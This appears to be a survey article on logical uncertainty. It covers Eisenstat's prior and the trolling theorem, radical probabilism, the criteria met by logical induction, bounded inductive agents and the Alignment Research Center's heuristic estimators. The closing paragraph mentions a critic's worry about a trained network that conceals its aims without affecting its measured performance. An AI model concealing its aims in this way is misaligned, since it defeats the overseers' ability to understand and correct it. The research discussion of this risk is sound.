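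The proof also shows that the limit depends only on which sentences are eventually revealed, not on their order. If the revealed sentences include every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the limiting beliefs form a probability distribution over its completions.

Convergence may be very slow. If Φ has 1,000 sentences, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways of making them true or false, and the proof allows a move of more than one percentage point each time the troll eliminates one of those ways.

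### What the prior cannot learn

| Property | Logical inductors | Eisenstat's prior |
|---|---|---|
| Each belief converges | Yes | Yes |
| Limiting beliefs are coherent | Yes | Yes, if every theorem is eventually revealed |
| The limit is the same for every order of the theorems | Not guaranteed | Yes |
| No belief of 0 or 1 before the revealed sentences settle the matter | Can fail on finitely many days | Yes, every day |
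| New beliefs are old ones conditioned | No | Yes |
| Beliefs reflect patterns before proofs arrive | Yes, for large enough n | No |

The main weakness of this approach is that the reasoner can't learn patterns. Suppose a slow program prints 0 on every input, and the reasoner has seen this confirmed for the first million inputs. Propositional logic doesn't connect the sentence about the next input to the earlier ones. If μ treats that sentence and its negation alike wherever they occur, the reasoner's belief in it is still exactly 1/2. A logical inductor's prices for such a sequence would tend to 1, by provability induction.

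The floor is also very low for most sentences, because the probabilities μ gives to all sentences sum to 1. At most 100 sentences can have a floor of 1% or more. One reader of the illustrated version objected that, for any fixed range strictly between 0 and 1, the probabilities of all but finitely many sentences can swing across it. The sentences "digit n of π is a 7", for n = 1, 2, 3, …, seem to deserve equal treatment, but their floors must shrink to 0 as n grows.

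The reasoner never learns that somebody is trolling it. Even after seeing a thousand theorems chosen to count against φ, it expects the next sentence to be a fresh draw from μ. It also expects to find out eventually whether each independent sentence is true, but no theorem prover will tell it.

*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* tries to add learning. Its procedure also draws random programs that accept or reject lists of sentences within a time limit, and discards those that reject the sentences seen so far. One program might reject every list that contradicts the output of a particular computer. If that output keeps turning out to be correct, the procedure keeps the program, and the reasoner comes to trust the computer.

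The post does not prove that this works. A later note by its author withdraws part of the argument, because a rule can hold for a long time and then reject both φ and not-φ, and the procedure then drops it. The reasoner would then expect even well-supported rules to fail. Predicting a stream of theorems causes another problem. The prior is computable because φ or not-φ almost certainly appears by a known time, but a sensible reasoner may expect neither to appear for a very long time.

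Demski calls logical induction "still the gold standard" and hoped in 2018 that priors like Eisenstat's would acquire more of its properties. He has since called Eisenstat's prior dumb and suspects that any prior that escapes trolling will be similarly dumb. The trolling theorem doesn't establish this, since it doesn't cover reasoners that condition on how they came to see a proof.

### Whether rational updating must be conditioning

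Demski now defends an alternative, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's radical probabilism, in which beliefs can change rationally without conditioning. Huttegger (2017), in *Radical Probabilism*, quotes Jeffrey's summary that it can be "probabilities all the way down, to the roots", with no certainties underneath. Jeffrey was thinking of uncertain observations, such as the colour of a cloth in dim light, while Demski is interested in reasoners that change their minds by thinking for longer.

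The usual defence of conditioning is a Dutch book argument. Suppose a reasoner's probability for φ given ψ is 75%, but a bookmaker knows that the reasoner will price a $1 bet on φ at 60 cents after learning ψ. The bookmaker sells the reasoner this bet for 75 cents, void if ψ is false, and buys it back for 60 cents if ψ proves true. The bookmaker also makes a small side bet against ψ, which spreads the 15 cents of profit over both outcomes and guarantees a gain.

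Demski objects that the bookmaker must know the new price in advance. If that price could equally well be 90 cents, the bookmaker can't tell whether to sell or buy the first bet. A reasoner that hasn't finished a calculation doesn't know its own future price either. A bookmaker with enough time could compute LIA's next prices, but the logical induction criterion doesn't cover such bookmakers.

Radical probabilism still constrains how beliefs change over time. Today's belief should equal the reasoner's expectation of its later belief, since otherwise the reasoner should change its mind already. Garrabrant and colleagues prove an asymptotic version of this for logical inductors. Beliefs should also converge, which ordinary conditioning doesn't guarantee even outside mathematics. Suppose a coin is fair, but a Bayesian is sure that it lands heads either one third or two thirds of the time, and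 starts with even odds. Whenever the numbers of heads and tails are equal, its belief in the two-thirds hypothesis is 1/2, and the next toss moves it to 1/3 or 2/3. Fair tosses make the numbers equal infinitely often, so the belief never converges.

The Bayesian can reply that the prior was bad and add the hypothesis of a fair coin. The trolling theorem rules out this kind of repair for arithmetic as long as the reasoner conditions on theorems themselves, because every computable prior that meets the theorem's premises fails. The Bayesian can also question whether endless swings are irrational, since the case against them depends on logical induction's looser notion of exploitation. A traditional Dutch book guarantees the bookmaker a profit, but a trader that buys φ at a low price may be left with a worthless share if the price never recovers.

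Another defence of conditioning is that any change of belief can be described as conditioning on something. If belief in φ moves from 1/2 to 2/3, one can invent an event that is twice as likely if φ is true as if it is false, and say that the reasoner observed it. Demski accepts this description but points out that the factor of two was calculated from the new belief, so Bayes' rule played no part in finding that belief.

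Giving up conditioning brings back the self-modification problem that Demski started from. An agent that changes its beliefs in some other way may want to rewrite itself to use conditioning, which would make it easier to troll. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, Demski calls the assumptions behind his original argument for conditioning on proofs highly questionable, partly because of the trolling theorem.

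LIA also has no prior to evaluate. With a fixed prior, a critic can work out what the reasoner would believe after any given list of proofs and reject the prior if those beliefs are absurd. The critic can't do this with LIA because its traders learn many facts "behind the scenes", as Benson-Tilsen puts it. To find out what LIA would believe after a proof, the critic has to run it up to the day the proof appears.

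Demski grants that radical probabilism replaces the question of where priors come from with that of where updates come from. In LIA, updates come from the list of traders and their weights, so a critic could examine that list instead of a prior. But the logical induction criterion accepts any order of the traders, and Demski sees no reason why one logical inductor should trust another about an independent sentence, even if the other has thought for much longer.

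## Whether logical induction solved the problem of logical uncertainty

A solution to the problem of logical uncertainty could be a criterion that separates rational beliefs from irrational ones, an algorithm that meets such a criterion, or a practical method. The logical induction algorithm (LIA) provably meets the logical induction criterion, but it is far too slow to use. The main disagreement is over whether the criterion is the right standard.

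Garrabrant and colleagues call their result a "partial solution" to the problem of logical uncertainty. They add that it was never clear what would count as a satisfactory solution, so researchers had listed things that a good reasoner should do.

### The 17 demands

Their own list collects 17 such demands from earlier work. The table compares it with what they prove.

| | Demand | Met by LIA? |
|---|---|---|
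| 1 | A program can compute the probabilities | Yes |
| 2 | Limiting beliefs are coherent | Yes |
| 3 | Beliefs are roughly coherent before proofs arrive | For large enough n |
| 4 | Probabilities match the frequency of similar truths | For large enough n |
| 5 | Calibration | Average error keeps returning to 0, but need not stay there |
| 6 | No certainty without proof | In the limit |
| 7 | Every consistent theory that a program can list has positive probability | In the limit |
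| 8 | Beliefs dominate the universal semimeasure | In the limit |
| 9 | Conditional probabilities are roughly Bayesian | Yes, for suitable conditions consistent with the base theory |
| 10 | The reasoner knows what it believes | For large enough n |
| 11 | The reasoner trusts its later beliefs | For large enough n |
| 12 | Nobody can run a Dutch book against it in practice | No efficient trader exploits it |
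| 13 | Belief in a general law approaches certainty as the examples accumulate | No |
| 14 | The algorithm is efficient | No |
| 15 | The reasoner can direct its thinking | No |
| 16 | Answers to counterpossible questions are reasonable | Unclear |
| 17 | Old evidence supports new theories | Unclear |

Garrabrant and colleagues designed LIA only to be computable and hard to exploit, and the other ten of their first twelve results follow from those two properties. They take this as evidence that the criterion captures part of what good reasoning is. The evidence is weaker than the number of results suggests, because none of the twelve restricts the prices on any particular day.

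Any computable method whose limiting beliefs are coherent and give every correct calculation probability 1 shares logical induction's failure on general laws. Suppose such a method's limiting beliefs also gave "every number has property F" probability 1 whenever each instance had probability 1. Starting from calculations and adding one "for all" or "there is" at a time, one can show that these beliefs would give probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. But a formula of arithmetic can define the limit of any computable sequence of beliefs, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define truth in arithmetic.

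### Telling an inductor what to think about

In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage asked for an extension of probability theory that would account for the effort of thinking. Garrabrant and colleagues turn this into the requirement that a reasoner be able to focus on the claims that matter for a decision and stop once the right choice is clear.

Oesterheld and co-authors Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer describe an agent choosing between 60 cents for certain and a bet that pays $1 if the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π is a 1 and nothing otherwise. If the agent gives the digit a 50% chance of being a 1, it should take the 60 cents. If it could calculate the digit first, it would get $1 half the time and take the 60 cents the other half, for an average of 80 cents, so the calculation is worth up to 20 cents.

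A calculation that uses less computation might move the probability only to 70% or 30%, with equal chances. The agent would then expect 70 cents half the time and 60 cents the other half, so this calculation is worth 5 cents. One that moved the probability only to 55% or 45% would be worth nothing, since the agent would take the 60 cents either way.

To rank calculations this way, an agent has to predict how each would change its beliefs. A logical inductor's prices could help. If r is the sentence "the faster calculation prints yes" and φ is the claim about the digit, dividing the price of "φ and r" by the price of r gives the probability of φ after a yes. But LIA does not use its prices to choose what to compute.

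A user could move traders that bet on φ to the front of LIA's list, or have D search for proofs of φ first. Either change helps only if the user already knows which facts bear on φ, which is much of what they wanted to find out. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a separate program that uses an inductor for advice. That program would also have to decide how long to spend ranking calculations before doing one.

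### Old evidence

By 1915, astronomers had known for more than half a century that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein showed that year that general relativity gives the right figure, which counted strongly in its favour although nobody had observed anything new. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that Bayes' theorem does not explain this support. If an observation e already has probability 1, then P(T | e) = P(T) for every theory T, so e cannot support T.

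Daniel Garber and Richard Jeffrey speculated in 1983 that an account of logical uncertainty would help, and it is easy to see how it might. Let c be "the equations of theory T give the observed figure". Given the observation, T can be true only if c is. "T and c" is therefore as probable as T, and

P(T | c) = P(T) / P(c).

If T has a probability of 5% and c has a probability of 10%, finishing the calculation raises T's probability to 50%. A logically omniscient Bayesian gets no such increase, because it gives c a probability of 0 or 1 from the start. A logical inductor can be unsure of c, so its price for T conditional on c can be higher than its current price for T. However, its price for T after the calculation need not equal that earlier conditional price.

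This explains how old evidence supports a theory that somebody has already formulated. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, a strong solution would also explain how to generate new theories, but logical induction offers only brute force for that. LIA goes through every polynomial-time method of detecting patterns, one after another.

LIA also gives a new trader no credit for what it would have predicted correctly before it joined. Trader number 100 starts with the same tiny weight whether its rule fits everything D has released so far or none of it. It can earn little from the old sentences, because their prices have mostly settled, but it can use the old data to choose its future bets. Garrabrant and colleagues say that inductors do solve the problem in this weak sense, since they keep getting better at using patterns in data they have already seen.

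Paying new traders for past days would create a different problem. Some program has the answers for the first 99 days written into it, and that program would collect the largest reward. Scientists have the same worry about a theory adjusted to fit the known facts. A penalty for long programs would help, because a program that stores many unrelated answers has to be long, but the logical induction criterion includes no such penalty.

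### Practical use

Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are not intended for practical use. But the basic method of Solomonoff induction, which is to consult many experts, reward the accurate ones and penalise complexity, is now common in statistics and machine learning, and they hope that logical induction will likewise lead to practical methods.

They also propose an experiment with a narrow subject and a set of very fast traders. It would replace LIA's exhaustive search with a standard approximation method, such as gradient descent, to find prices at which the traders nearly stop trading. They leave it as an empirical question whether such a system would learn to respect logical patterns.

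The trader that buys both sides shows why this could work. At prices of 50 and 30 cents, it orders 0.2 shares of each sentence. A program that raises each price by 50 cents per share ordered reaches 60 and 40 cents in one step, and the trader stops buying.

Finding the balancing prices is easy for this trader because it buys less as prices rise. Other traders may buy more as prices rise, and small price adjustments can then cycle or move away from the balancing prices. The proof for LIA also requires the sum of the market maker's daily errors to be finite, and an approximate method might not ensure this.

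### The comparison with the Dutch book argument

The strongest claim for logical induction is that its criterion does for bounded reasoners what the Dutch book argument did for ideal ones. Ramsey and de Finetti derived the laws of probability from a single requirement about betting, and Garrabrant and colleagues likewise derive many demands on bounded reasoners from one. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) describes the result as a precise version of the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that traders cannot reliably beat market prices.

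The logical induction criterion doesn't specify a prior, so it allows reasoners to start with foolish beliefs. This is no reason to reject the comparison with the Dutch book argument, which also allows such beliefs. Someone who is 99% sure that the Moon is made of cheese can avoid a Dutch book if their other odds are consistent with that belief.

A more serious difference is that no finite record of prices can violate the logical induction criterion, so the criterion gives no grounds for criticising any particular belief that a bounded reasoner holds now. The Dutch book argument can show that a person's odds are irrational today, and such criticism was much of its purpose.

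A more modest view is that logical induction is a beginning. In their shorter 2017 account, Garrabrant and colleagues call it a "first step" towards models of rational behaviour for agents that must reason about themselves with limited deductive power. They already see one theoretical use for it, replacing the logically omniscient agents in models from game theory and economics. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* similarly suggests that researchers could make progress on bounded rationality by adding the missing estimates to the theory.

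In 2026 Levine introduced logical induction to mathematicians through a problem about cooperation. Two programs can read each other's code, and each has to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and two FairBots cooperate with each other.

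FairBot either finds a proof or does not, but an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need a degree of confidence before any proof is available. Levine offers logical induction as "one answer", which would assign a probability to the sentence "the opponent cooperates". Levine thus presents logical induction as something mathematicians should know about, but directs their work to a different question. The open problem at the end of that part of the survey is about the lengths of proofs that programs like FairBot need.

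### From beliefs to choices

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer extended the approach from beliefs to choices. An agent that simply maximises its expected reward according to a logical inductor's prices can fail, as the choice between the $5 and $10 bills shows. Their theory therefore does not use conditional beliefs about options the agent never takes.

The agent faces an endless series of choices, each with a reward between 0 and 1. In every round it picks an option and estimates the reward it will get. A *hypothesis* is a rule that recommends an option each round and promises a reward. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* has to meet two conditions:

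- In the long run, its estimates do not exceed its rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent keeps testing it by taking the options it recommends, and the total amount by which the rewards fall short of the promises grows without limit.

The agent now chooses between the bills, scoring 0.5 for printing 5 and 1 for printing 10. One hypothesis always recommends printing 10 and promises a score of 1. Whenever the agent tests this hypothesis, it scores 1, so the hypothesis's shortfall stays at 0. The agent can therefore estimate less than 1 on only finitely many rounds. Since its estimates cannot exceed its scores on average, it must print 10 in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

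This requires the agent to experiment. If a bad hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it, however poor its record. The theory allows these tests to become rare. Because rewards stay between 0 and 1, rare tests don't lower the agent's average reward in the long run, but in real life a single test might be disastrous.

Oesterheld and co-authors construct such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis has some wealth and cannot bid more than that. The highest bidder pays its bid, which serves as the agent's estimate of its reward. The agent then follows that hypothesis's recommendation, and the hypothesis receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets an allowance, which for hypothesis i in round n could be 1/(n·i²). Each hypothesis's allowances add up to an unlimited total over time, so none is permanently prevented from bidding. But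 over the first million rounds, the allowances to all hypotheses together total only about 24. Since hypotheses can't spend money they don't have, the agent's estimates exceed its rewards by at most 24 in total over those rounds, or about 0.00002 per round.

The auction also avoids LIA's slow search for prices that balance every trader's orders, since finding the highest bid is much easier. If the hypotheses need about g(t) steps in round t, the agent needs g(t) times a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. Oesterheld and co-authors also prove that, under mild conditions, the agent cannot be as fast as the hypotheses it tests.

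Although this agent is efficient, it does not assign probabilities to sentences as a logical inductor does. It estimates the reward of the option it takes, and its estimates for related questions need not agree. The paper leaves open whether a modified criterion would restore the kind of coherence that logical inductors have.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh cite both theories as evidence that markets are useful models of bounded reasoners, and propose building learning systems out of markets. In their "deep market", many small programs bid at each step for the right to act and collect any reward, and the winner pays the previous owner. Suppose one program buys this right for 7, improves the situation, and sells the right for 9 to another program, which then earns a reward of 10. The first program makes a profit of 2 without receiving the reward itself, so programs can also profit from useful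 preparation.

Such systems are older than logical induction, and John Holland's "bucket brigade" is an early example. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's new proposal is a wide market, which divides the state of the world into separate goods so that each program has to value only the goods it uses. Finding balancing prices for many goods is often intractable. The proposal assumes an algorithm that finds them, so it does not remove the main obstacle to a practical LIA.

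### Estimates that come with their reasons

A logical inductor's price reflects the bets of many traders but comes with no supporting argument, whereas a mathematician who expects a conjecture to be true can usually say why. Someone who wants reasons may therefore feel that logical induction answers the wrong question. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) do not go that far, but they ask for a theory of estimates that follow from arguments.

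"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" starts from a rule that mathematicians already use informally. If you have probabilities for A and B and know of no connection between them, you estimate the probability of "A and B" as P(A) × P(B), and revise the estimate if you find a connection. For example, you can use this rule to estimate how many pairs of primes below a million differ by 2. A number near x is prime with a probability of about 1/ln x. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold with a probability of about 1/(ln x)². Adding this up for every x below a million gives about 6,250 pairs.

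But the two events are connected. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is odd too, which makes it twice as likely to be prime. Accounting for divisibility by other primes, such as 3 and 5, lowers the probability by smaller amounts. Together, these corrections raise the estimate by about 32%, to 8,250. The true number is 8,169.

The same reasoning applies to computations. Let a, b and c be fair coin tosses, each 0 or 1. Gate A outputs 1 if at least one of a and b is 1 and exactly one of a and c is 1. Gate B outputs 1 if at least one of b and c is 1 and exactly one of a and c is 1. A circuit outputs 1 if exactly one of the two gates does. How likely is the circuit to output 1?

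1. Treat everything as independent. Each gate outputs 1 with probability 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, so exactly one does with probability 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 = 30/64, or about 47%.
2. Notice that both gates test whether exactly one of a and c is 1. If this test fails, both gates output 0. If it succeeds, each outputs 1 with probability 3/4, and exactly one does with probability 2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/8. The estimate falls to 1/2 × 3/8, or about 19%.
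3. Notice that both gates also depend on b. When the test succeeds, both gates output 1 if b is 1, and exactly one does if b is 0. The probability is 1/2 × 1/2, or 25%.

The last answer is exact. A small circuit in the paper by Christiano and colleagues has the same first estimate and the same true value. Anyone can check each step and see which connection changed the number. The second step is a valid improvement, but it overshoots.

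Christiano and colleagues want a *heuristic estimator*, an efficient program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess. They list six properties it should have:

- It estimates any constant at its own value.
- Its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates.
- It respects proofs, so an argument based on a proof that a quantity is at least 0 keeps the estimate at or above 0.
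- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering arguments makes no difference.
- It treats quantities as independent when no argument connects them.

In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six.

They also distinguish two reasons why an estimate may be wrong. One is chance, as when a stretch of numbers happens to contain unusually few primes. The other is that someone may find a connection that overturns the argument, which the estimated probability does not allow for. For example, the simple argument predicts with probability 1 that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1. But one number in each pair is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

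Fermat's last theorem gives a less obvious case. The simple estimate assigns probability 1 to a³ + b³ = c³ having a solution in positive whole numbers. The equation has none, and the estimate collapses once one works out the consequences of how any solution would generate others. For fourth powers, the first estimate is 2.8%, and a few corrections change it to 2.3%, then 1.4%, 1.7% and 2.2%.

Valid arguments can make an estimate worse, so someone who chooses which arguments to present can mislead an estimator, much as Demski's troll misleads a Bayesian by choosing theorems. Christiano and colleagues treat this cherry-picking as a problem for their own programme.

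In their comparison with logical induction, Christiano and colleagues consider what happens when someone finds an argument like the one about primes. A logical inductor would not automatically change its price for the claim that infinitely many such pairs exist. It would give weight to arguments of this kind only after they had predicted well in other cases. Christiano and colleagues say that people, too, trust these arguments partly because they have worked, and now want to know why they work. They think that theories of inductive reasoning may help to set standards for an estimator, but are not good estimators themselves.

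The two approaches could therefore work together. Only the logical inductor exists so far, but if somebody wrote an efficient heuristic estimator, a trader could bet on its estimates, and the inductor would learn to follow them wherever they beat its prices. This would test which of the estimator's arguments to trust.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) added the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it expects further arguments to raise an estimate, the estimate should already be higher. Logical inductors satisfy a similar condition asymptotically.

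In 2025 the programme adopted a more concrete goal, which the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding the outputs of neural networks. Sampling is a natural baseline because it requires no insight into how a computation works, but it is infeasible for very rare events. Distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² takes about 2²⁵⁶ samples, whereas it can sometimes be done quickly by analysing a circuit's structure. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, states the guiding conjecture, the matching sampling principle. It holds that whatever random sampling can estimate, some algorithm that uses the structure of the problem can estimate at least as well.

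*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives a method for estimating the average loss of simple neural networks with many units in each layer and random, untrained weights. The method does not run the networks on samples, and the paper shows by proof and experiment that it is substantially more efficient than sampling. The Alignment Research Center also reports fairly general methods for problems that involve averages of random products. These results support the conjecture in special cases, but they do not provide the general estimator sought in the 2022 paper, and untrained networks lack the learned structure that makes trained ones hard to explain.

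One critic in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* doubts that the approach will explain the behaviour that matters most in trained networks. The critic argues that if a network conceals its aims without affecting its measured performance, an explanation of limited size would have to include that concealment while leaving out countless other details that do not affect performance either. Someone who had rejoined ARC replied that the centre had much clearer answers to most such questions in 2026 than in 2025.
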